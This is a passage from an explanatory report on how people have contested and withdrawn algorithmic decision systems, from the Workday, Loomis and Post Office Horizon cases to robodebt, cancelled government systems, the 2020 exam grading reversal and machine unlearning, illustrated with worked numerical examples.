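These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date it took effect. The rules for systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by Slovenia's communications regulator,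 AKOS. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the areas affected. As of December 2026, the rule on feedback loops has been enacted but does not yet apply in those areas. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only if a system is high-risk, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on it before the new date.

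The same regulation makes evidence of bias easier to collect. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias where this was strictly necessary. The EU has extended that permission to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems. This may help an institution find a disparity in its own decisions, but it does not give the people affected any data.

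Since February 2025, Article 5 of the Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban and the risk assessment entries in the high-risk list both cover predictions about people. A system that ranks streets by expected burglaries, like the one in the urn model, therefore largely falls outside both, even though its feedback loop is the best studied.

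### Secret scores in Wisconsin, Houston and Arkansas

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 22, so challengers rely on older law. Against public bodies, they can invoke the constitutional right to due process, which usually includes a fair chance to contest a decision that takes away liberty or property. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976, courts deciding how much process is due have weighed the person's interest, the risk of error, the value of a further safeguard, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

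Administrative efficiency is therefore relevant, but not always decisive. For example, suppose an agency could cut wrongful reductions in home care from 5 to 1 per cent of cases by reviewing each case at a cost of $100. If a wrongful reduction deprives someone of care worth $6,000, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.04 × $6,000 = $240 per case. Judges don't usually do this calculation, but it shows why an objection to the cost of reviews is incomplete without an estimate of the errors they would prevent.

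In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's due process challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing. Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a car used in a drive-by shooting. When refusing him probation, the judge mentioned his high score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the chance of reoffending. Its manufacturer treated the weights as a trade secret. The court accepted this because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score. It also found that the judge had other reasons for the sentence and would have imposed the same one without the score.

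The court did set conditions on using the score. It may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and judges must receive a written warning about the tool's secret weights, concerns about racial disparities, and the need to keep re-checking the tool as populations change. But a judge who has read the warning can still use the score, and a defendant who cannot see how it works will struggle to show that it affected the sentence. COMPAS was a statistical score whose weights stayed fixed between revisions, and the case did not concern a feedback loop.

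Teachers in Houston got further with their challenge. Their school district hired the software company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers. The model was refitted to each year's tests and compared teachers with one another, so correcting one teacher's data could change everybody's score. The district refused to recalculate individual scores because it would have had to pay to rerun the whole analysis, which would also have changed other teachers' scores. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores from the limited material SAS made available.

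In May 2017 a federal court in Texas let the teachers' due process claim go to trial but rejected their other main claims. It did not order SAS to publish its formula. The court reasoned that a public body that bases dismissals on a secret algorithm may have to drop the policy, without the company having to reveal the algorithm. The parties settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify, and paid $237,000 in legal fees.

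Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care each disabled person received. The state then introduced an algorithm, a fixed set of rules that sorted people into levels of need by their answers to a long questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, lost 24 of her 56 weekly hours, The Verge reported in 2018. Disabled people sued, and in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order against the system, because the department had not told the public about the algorithm when it consulted on the change. The people who sued had gone without meals and washing and faced a higher risk of falls, so a later payment could not have made up for the loss. A trial court struck down the rule in 2018.

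The Houston teachers had to show that nobody could check a score, and the Arkansas residents had to show that the state had skipped a required step. Neither group had to prove that the algorithm had misjudged a particular person. But the Arkansas litigation did expose an error. The Verge reported that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy and miscalculated the care of hundreds of people. Without a lawsuit, the experts who understood the rules might never have had to explain them under questioning.

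A procedural victory has an obvious limit. A state that loses because it failed to consult can consult properly and adopt similar rules again.

### Fifteen thousand applicants against Workday

Private employers don't owe job applicants due process or a public consultation, so Derek Mobley relied on discrimination law when he sued Workday in 2023. He alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's software, which more than 11,500 organisations use, and had been rejected every time.

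Workday's first defence was that employers, not Workday, decide whom to hire. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be the employers' agent. If employers had handed Workday part of the job of rejecting applicants, Workday could be liable. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this reasoning treats a recommendation as part of the decision.

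Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, May 2025) allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who chose to join. To prove disparate impact, the applicants must identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage to a protected group, but they need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Lin thought they could address these points as a group, since all of them had allegedly competed "on unequal footing" because of the same recommendation system. At this stage, they needed only plausible allegations.

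The order also records an allegation of something close to a feedback loop. According to the complaint, a tool called Workday Assessment Connector detects when an employer disfavours candidates from a protected group and then recommends such candidates less often, so a recruiter's past rejections would affect later recommendations. Workday told the court that the tool only connects employers to other companies' AI, but offered no evidence for this at the time. The complaint also mentions pymetrics, whose models learned from employers' current staff. No court has decided whether any Workday tool learned from recruiters' rejections, and the tools now central to the dispute mainly match résumés to jobs.

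#### Getting the evidence

Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims, and pointed to two appeals courts that agreed, HR Dive reported. The judge rejected that argument on 6 March. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* describes the ruling as unsurprising, because other courts and regulators had accepted such claims for years. In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

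A ruling in May on what evidence the applicants could obtain may matter more. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that the applicants asked for Workday's own bias tests and its customers' records of applicants, and that the court refused both requests. The tests were confidential legal advice, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and the company used the results to get that advice. Publicly mentioning that it tests for bias did not oblige Workday to reveal the results. The court also found that Workday did not control the customers' records, because the contract gives ownership to the customer (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Some of the employers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

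The applicants did obtain Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its staff, so the court thought the reports might show what the company knew about possible disparities. But they contain much less evidence than the records of thousands of employers. The ruling also gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues advise. Such a test may still lead a company to fix its software, but the people affected won't see the results.

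In June the judge let the applicants add claims under California law, including claims for people who live and applied for jobs outside California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California and can be directly liable for its own part in screening. Under this reasoning, the applicants don't first have to prove that each employer broke the law. The judge rejected a separate theory that Workday is itself an employer, because the applicants had added it without permission.

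#### Linking the score to the rejection

By November more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday asked the judge on 10 November to break up the group. It argued that no evidence showed its AI had scored most of these people. The data from the evidence-gathering stage did not include ages, and the applicants' own expert had declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday also pointed out that applicants described the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

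This last argument is a rough version of a comparison with a holdout, and it deserves an answer. If the software made no difference, the two groups of employers should indeed treat applicants alike. But most applications fail anyway, so rejections alone are poor evidence in either direction. Suppose that an applicant normally has a 2 per cent chance of an interview and that biased software halves it. The chances of 100 rejections in a row are then

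0.98^100 ≈ 13 per cent without the software, and 0.99^100 ≈ 37 per cent with it.

Such a record is less than three times as likely with the biased software as without it, so one applicant's experience is weak evidence of bias. Records from thousands of applicants could show the difference clearly. If the judge breaks up the group, each person will have to proceed alone with the weaker kind of evidence. The court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

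The applicants also have less federal support than before. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission backed Mobley early on, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private lawsuits can continue.

A separate California case concerns the earlier steps of a challenge, seeing and correcting the information a company holds. In January 2026 two job applicants sued Eightfold AI, another hiring-software company, alleging that it secretly scores applicants from 0 to 5. The *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. complaint* relies on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on consumer reports. According to Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026), the applicants argue that Eightfold's scores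 are such reports, so people should have had a chance to correct mistakes. They would not have to prove discrimination. If they win, future applicants could learn what a company holds on them, but correcting a file would not change how the model scores everyone else.

| Case | Type of system | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | Statistical score with fixed weights between revisions | Challenge failed | The judge had other grounds for the sentence |
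| Houston teachers | Statistical model refitted every year | Settlement in the teachers' favour | Nobody could verify an individual score |
| Arkansas home care | Fixed rules | Court struck down the rule | The state had not consulted properly |
| Mobley v. Workday | Several AI tools, one of which allegedly learns from recruiters | Undecided | Applicants must show that the tools scored them and caused a disadvantage |

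### When people have to disprove a computer

Australia's robodebt scheme shifted the burden of proof to people on benefits by spreading their yearly income evenly over fortnights. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months appeared to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight throughout, so the system treated the benefits as overpaid. To avoid a debt, the student had to find payslips or bank statements that could be several years old.

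Individual challenges often succeeded without changing the robodebt scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefits appeals, ruled that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the decisions, and officials kept using averaging. When Madeleine Masterton sued in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which removed the immediate reason for a ruling. The Federal Court did not declare such a debt invalid until November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. By then the government had used averaging to claim about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. Because robodebt was a fixed rule, the government could have stopped the harm by changing that rule after the first tribunal decisions.

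In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority used a model, starting in 2013, that was trained on applications officials had previously judged correct or incorrect. The model sent high-scoring applications to an official for a manual check without explaining the score. For years, one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If the results of those checks went into later training data, the model would have learned mainly about people it had already flagged, much as police find more crime where they patrol. Public accounts establish that the model discriminated, but they don't measure this kind of feedback loop.

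The model was only part of the problem. Officials pursued some groups of parents through separate fraud investigations, and they demanded back a whole year's allowance over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Retraining the model to be fair would have changed who came under suspicion, but not how much they had to repay. Parents who asked what they had done wrong received files with many pages blacked out. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so a parent could prove that a mistake was trivial and still lose. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, and the data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data.

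### The English presumption that computers work

From 1999 the British Post Office recorded sales and cash in local branches with Horizon, ordinary accounting software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed manager of the branch, and often prosecuted. More than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on the basis of Horizon evidence, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* gives a lower figure of over 700, probably because it leaves out cases brought by other prosecutors.

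English criminal law made these cases harder to defend. A 1984 act required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the machine was working properly. According to Computer Weekly, Parliament removed that requirement on the advice of the Law Commission, an official body that proposes legal reforms. Courts then presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change and no longer had to show that Horizon was reliable.

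The presumption has a practical justification, because without it prosecutors might need an expert witness for every phone record or breath test. But a system that is reliable overall can still often be wrong in the cases that reach court. Suppose that in one year the software wrongly reports a shortfall at 1 per cent of 10,000 branches, and someone steals from another 0.5 per cent. The software reports no false shortfall at 99 per cent of branches, but nobody stole anything at 100 of the 150 branches with a reported shortfall.

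EWI's *Call for evidence*, a summary for expert witnesses, notes that the presumption that software worked properly no longer applies once a defendant shows that it may have been faulty. The prosecution must then prove that it worked. Subpostmasters struggled to show a possible fault because they could see the shortfall on the screen but not Fujitsu's log of known errors. The Post Office later resisted disclosing the log, arguing at one point that it did not control it. The applicants suing Workday have had a similar problem with employers' records.

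More than 500 subpostmasters eventually sued together, which let them afford a technical investigation. In December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. The judge compared the Post Office's insistence on its reliability to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Overturning convictions one by one took so long that Parliament quashed most of them through an act that took effect on 24 May 2024. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (July 2026) reported that reviews of about 100 prosecutions brought by the benefits department were still delayed.

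The presumption appears to remain in force in December 2026, even after the scandal. In January 2025 the UK Ministry of Justice asked for views in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), with responses due by 15 April. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, including AI, and to exclude material that a device merely records. In September 2026 the government still listed the consultation as closed, with no published outcome. One response, the *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence*, argued that developers and prosecutors should have to prove a system reliable, and that the known error rates of tools such as facial recognition should count in a defendant's favour.

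That reform would have helped the subpostmasters, because Horizon had bugs that an expert could find. But a system in a feedback loop may have no bugs, and the bank could prove that the settled loan model works properly. A borrower would need a rule that also made the bank show what would have happened at a lower price.

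## Why systems are hard to withdraw and what remains afterwards

When courts in Arkansas ruled against the state's home care algorithm, officials had to scramble to develop a new process and train human assessors because they couldn't simply go back to relying on nurses' judgement, as Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) recount in *The Fall of an Algorithm*. This is an example of momentum, in which a system becomes harder to change as budgets, skills, contracts and other systems come to depend on it.

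Suppose an agency employs 40 nurses to assess people's need for home care, and buys software to do the same job. During the trial the nurses are still at work, and the agency could return to the old method within days for about $50,000. But it bought the software to save money, so in the first year it cuts 30 of the posts. It then signs a five-year contract with a fee for leaving early. The payments office writes a program that sets each person's budget from their software score. By the fourth year the last experienced nurses have retired, and nobody has updated the assessment manual.

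Withdrawing the software would now cost $6 million: $3 million to recruit and train nurses, $1 million to leave the contract and $2 million to rebuild the payments program. If the software wrongly deprives people of care worth $1.5 million a year, then, leaving aside running costs, the value of the restored care would have covered the cost of withdrawal in 12 days during the trial. It would now take four years, even though the software does the same harm. The agency would pay the $6 million, but its clients bear the $1.5 million annual loss, so withdrawal may never make financial sense for the agency.

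The money the agency originally paid for the software is no reason to keep it, since withdrawal won't bring that money back. The $6 million is a reason, and a good system would build up the same kind of cost. A fixed rule can gain momentum too, but a learning system adds another difficulty. Once the nurses stop work, the agency has no new human assessments to check the software or train a replacement.

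The historian Thomas P. Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power, called this process technological momentum. People can redirect a young, small system fairly easily, but a large, mature one has its own engineers, investors and training courses, and does more to shape the society around it. Hughes therefore rejected both the view that technology determines how a society develops and the view that a society shapes its technology at will. He did not think that momentum made change impossible.

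### Users that nobody declared

The agency in the example at least knows that its payments program reads the scores. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), a paper by Google engineers, describes how organisations lose track of such connections. Technical debt is the programmer Ward Cunningham's term for the extra work that building software quickly creates later. In machine learning, much of that debt comes from how systems use one another's data.

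Suppose a bank writes its loan model's default forecasts to a shared file, and the marketing team starts using them to choose who receives credit card offers. Nobody tells the engineers who run the model. Sculley and colleagues call such a team an undeclared consumer. If the bank withdraws the model, the file stops updating, but the marketing team may keep using the last forecasts for months. The connection can also create an unplanned feedback loop, because card offers change how much people borrow, and their borrowing affects the next loan forecast.

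Correcting one model can make another less accurate. Suppose the loan model puts a group's default risk at 17 per cent when it is really 12. The mortgage team subtracts 5 points from that figure to get its own forecast. When the loan team later corrects the error, its forecast falls to 12 per cent and the mortgage team's falls from 12 to 7. Sculley and colleagues call a chain of such adjustments a correction cascade. It can reach a deadlock, in which improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

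The model may be a small part of what an organisation has to replace when it withdraws a machine learning system. "Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" estimates that a mature system might consist of at most 5 per cent machine learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which moves data in and out of a general-purpose package. Because engineers write the glue code for one package, trying another can become too expensive. Leaving retired code in place is also risky. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

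An organisation can limit these problems by controlling who can access a model's output and by labelling every data source so that engineers can trace what depends on it. The paper draws on its authors' experience and doesn't measure how often hidden connections occur. It discusses the cost of maintaining systems rather than withdrawing them because of harm, but an engineer who switches a model off has to find the same connections.

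### Judges who returned to their old habits

A system's effects can fade after it is deployed. In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) examined the results using data on more than one million criminal cases. Judges significantly changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only a little. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes eroded over time as judges returned to their previous habits.

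The agency's software replaced the nurses, while Kentucky's tool only advised the judges. The judges stayed in their posts, knew how to set bail without a score and could override the tool's recommendation. Their old habits also persisted. The tool's influence faded even though the state had not withdrawn it, so a risk score can remain compulsory while losing influence. Whether that is good depends on the score. In Kentucky, it also undid some of the change that reformers had hoped for.

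Something similar happened with sentencing in Virginia. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that defendants with higher risk scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) add that judges departed from the recommendations systematically, which suggests they had aims besides preventing reoffending. Unlike the volunteers who copied a biased AI in the hiring experiment, the judges had their own sentencing habits to return to.

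Human discretion can also help keep a flawed system in use. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in selective college admissions that detected no effect of arbitrary choices between models on applicants' outcomes, but warns against treating this as a general endorsement of human review. It cites research by Green showing that institutions have repeatedly used human oversight requirements to justify systems without fixing the systems' underlying problems.

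### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Governments sometimes withdraw automated systems, even established ones. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. The researchers found these systems in 2020 by asking experts and searching news reports and official documents. The table shows the factors behind the decisions. Most systems appear in more than one row.

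| Factor in the decision | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| A company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |
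| Other | 5 |

Officials were more than twice as likely to act on doubts about whether a system worked as on concerns about privacy or bias. The "legal action" category includes nine cases in which city councils banned a technology, so lawsuits and formal complaints account for at most ten cases.

Eighteen of the 61 cases were bans or moratoriums that came before any known use, mostly of facial recognition. Of the other 43, authorities stopped 3 during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after the system had gone into use. The researchers were less likely to find early cancellations, because a project that officials drop at a planning meeting seldom reaches the newspapers. The counts therefore don't show that systems become easier to cancel once they are running. Of the 31 cancellations of systems already in use, 18 resulted from a government review or legal challenge, and 17 involved investigative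 or critical media coverage.

The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited an independent review of PRECOBS, a predictive policing system it was testing, and used the findings in deciding to drop the system. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud wrongly targeted thousands of people. Both it and Australia's robodebt scheme, which lasted nearly four years, continued despite reviews, press coverage and legal challenges.

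Nobody knows how many systems these governments were using, so the study can't show how often systems are withdrawn. The 31 withdrawals would be almost a third of 100 systems, but about 0.3 per cent of 10,000. Redden and colleagues recommend public registers of automated systems, which would provide the total.

### What made systems easier to abandon

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns around the world against algorithms ranging from chatbots to fraud detection. Of these algorithms, 24 had been abandoned in at least one place and the rest had not. A typical campaign began when someone discovered the system or its harm. Critics then gathered evidence, publicised it and drew the owner into discussion, and finally the owner or a public authority decided what to do. These steps often overlapped or repeated.

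Owners gave up most of the abandoned systems by choice. Oregon decided to halt a child welfare tool two weeks after an Associated Press story about it, although its pilot had been running for four years. Withdrawals that courts or regulators imposed took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people who had lost home care spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before securing a settlement.

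Consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that institutions used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products were also easier to withdraw than systems on which other procedures relied, where withdrawal could have a "domino effect". The US National Eating Disorders Association, for example, took down its chatbot Tessa after users posted its harmful advice online. But the charity had recently dismissed its hotline staff, and removing the chatbot did not by itself reinstate them.

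The figure of 24 out of 40 is not a success rate, because the researchers chose cases that had enough public documentation and covered many fields, and they counted PredPol as abandoned when only some police departments had dropped it. They also relied on public explanations, and suspect that some owners had further reasons, such as pressure from shareholders or poor financial prospects.

They advise owners to limit dependencies and budget for a fallback. A holdout could provide part of that fallback. If nurses continued to assess a random 5 per cent of the agency's clients, the agency could measure the software's effects and would still employ people who knew how to do the assessments.

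### Old decisions and resold software

After withdrawing a system, most owners in these cases let its past decisions stand. As far as Johnson and colleagues could tell, employers did not look again at rejected résumés, and child welfare agencies did not reopen closed investigations. Idaho was an exception, because its settlement guaranteed people the care budgets they had before the algorithm cut them.

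Compensation was also rare and uneven. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose care it had cut, while hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. The organisation that had developed the algorithm did not contribute to the payment.

A vendor can also keep selling a product to other customers after one drops it. When Palo Alto and other cities dropped PredPol, dozens of American cities still had contracts with the company. The company changed its name to Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. In 2023 SoundThinking, which sells the ResourceRouter patrol software, acquired intellectual property from Geolitica.

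### Exam grades in Bangladesh

In August 2020, British exam boards cancelled grades that an algorithm had helped to set, one of the rare mass reversals of algorithmic decisions. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) studies what this reversal left behind. The paper uses the term "algorithmic imprint" for the effects of an algorithm that persist after people stop using it.

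A levels are British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries, often to win university places and scholarships. In Bangladesh, entering one subject cost about $574, and some families saved for years or borrowed to pay. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers there, nearly all of them twice, and had 103 informal conversations.

The country went into lockdown in mid-March 2020. One of the two boards operating there, Cambridge International Examinations, cancelled its summer exams in Britain and, three days later, everywhere else. At the start of April, teachers learned that they would instead have to estimate each student's grade from past work and rank all the students in each subject, with no ties. The board would then standardise the grades using the school's results from earlier years.

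The formula needed a strict ranking to decide which students got which grade. As a simplified example, suppose that in the past a school's top 20 per cent received an A and the next 30 per cent a B. In a class of ten, the formula would give an A to the first two students and a B to the next three. Even if a teacher thought the second and third students were equally good, one would get an A and the other a B.

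The method suited Bangladesh badly. Many students there did most of their work in the last 30 to 60 days before an exam, so earlier marks were a poor guide to how they would have done. Few schools had kept careful records, because coursework had never counted before. Some made up for this by setting many old exam papers as online tests, and many students copied from the published answers. Teachers also marked practice exams harshly to make students work harder, and many assumed that the algorithm would correct for this by raising the grades. They had to submit everything by 16 June, about six weeks before the board first explained its procedure.

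When the results came out on 11 August, students protested around the world. Many in Bangladesh blamed their teachers, the only people they could reach. One teacher had 83 missed calls in two hours. On 17 August the board withdrew the results and announced that no student would receive a grade below their teacher's estimate. The grades of all 33 students in the study rose or stayed the same, and many students apologised to their teachers.

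But the teachers had made those estimates while ranking their students for the algorithm, and the board did not ask them to start again. All 14 said they would have graded differently without the ranking. "The ghost of the algorithm is still there," one of them said. The teachers were never paid for the extra work, and they and their students described a lasting sense of injustice.

The boards applied a fixed statistical procedure to a single set of exams, and it did not learn from the grades it produced. Ehsan and colleagues note that it lacked a sophisticated machine learning component. The case therefore shows that a process can outlast the formula it was built for, even without a feedback loop.

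The evidence for how much the ranking mattered is limited. The teachers were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and the interviewers had introduced the idea of an imprint before asking them to reflect on it. Nobody regraded the students without a ranking, so it is unknown how many grades would have changed. Some of the hardship came from the pandemic, since any replacement for the exams would have needed teachers' estimates or something like them. The ranking is the part most clearly traceable to the algorithm, and the board could have removed it by asking for new grades.

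### What deletion can and cannot undo

People who object to a system often demand that its owner delete it. Deletion can mean several things, the simplest of which is erasing data. If a bank erases a borrower's record, future models won't be trained on it, but the current model already was, and erasing the record doesn't change that model.

Machine unlearning removes a record's influence from a model that has already been trained. This is easy when the model is just an average. Take the lender that saw 14 of 20 trial borrowers repay and so estimated a repayment rate of 70 per cent. To unlearn one borrower who repaid, it calculates

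(20 × 0.70 − 1) / 19 = 13/19 ≈ 68.4 per cent,

exactly what it would have found without that person. A neural network offers no such shortcut, and the surest method is to train it again without the record. Engineers can reduce the cost by splitting the data into ten parts, say, and training a separate model on each, so that removing a record means retraining only one of the ten. Other methods adjust the existing model directly. They are cheaper, but it is harder to prove that the record's influence has gone.

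The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has required some companies to delete entire models. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models developed with users' photos. The FTC had accused the company of misleading users about facial recognition and about what happened to their photos when they closed their accounts. A deletion order stops a company from profiting from data it obtained or used improperly. It differs from a ban on use, such as the five-year ban on facial recognition that the FTC imposed on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which Johnson and colleagues include among their cases.

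| Remedy | The model in use | Past decisions | Other models trained on its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing data | Unchanged until someone retrains it | Stand | Unchanged |
| Machine unlearning | Loses the record's influence, fully or in part | Stand | Unchanged |
| Deleting the model | Gone | Stand | Unchanged unless the order covers them and someone finds them |

None of these remedies gives a refused applicant a loan or cancels an arrest. They also cannot supply information that a system prevented anyone from collecting. If the lender unlearned all 20 trial loans, it would no longer believe that only 70 per cent of the group repays, but it would have no evidence that the true figure is 85 per cent.

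If a deleted model wrote some of the labels used to train another model, the second model keeps the mistakes it learned from them. The second model's owner would have to find those labels and retrain it without them. If the use of those labels was never declared, the second model may not appear on any list of systems that depend on the deleted one. Ehsan and colleagues give a related example from Facebook, which stopped using its facial recognition algorithm but still had models trained with the data.

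Police records show how long the effects can last. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but software has sent 90 per cent of patrols to district A, and officers have discovered 900 incidents there and 100 in district B. The police delete the software and divide patrols evenly, so that new discoveries also divide evenly. After n of them, A's share of all the records is

(900 + n/2) / (1,000 + n).

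That share falls to 55 per cent only after 7,000 new incidents, seven times the original number. If the police had gone back to using a map of past crime instead of dividing patrols evenly, the old records would still have led them to send most patrols to A.

The department could correct the records immediately if it had a log of where the software sent patrols. The filter from the urn model would leave about 90 discoveries in each district. But the department couldn't make this correction if it had deleted the log along with the software. People who want to contest old decisions may also need a working copy of the model to show what it did. It would therefore be better to stop using a system but keep a sealed copy of the model and its logs for investigators and courts, and delete them only when the claims are settled.
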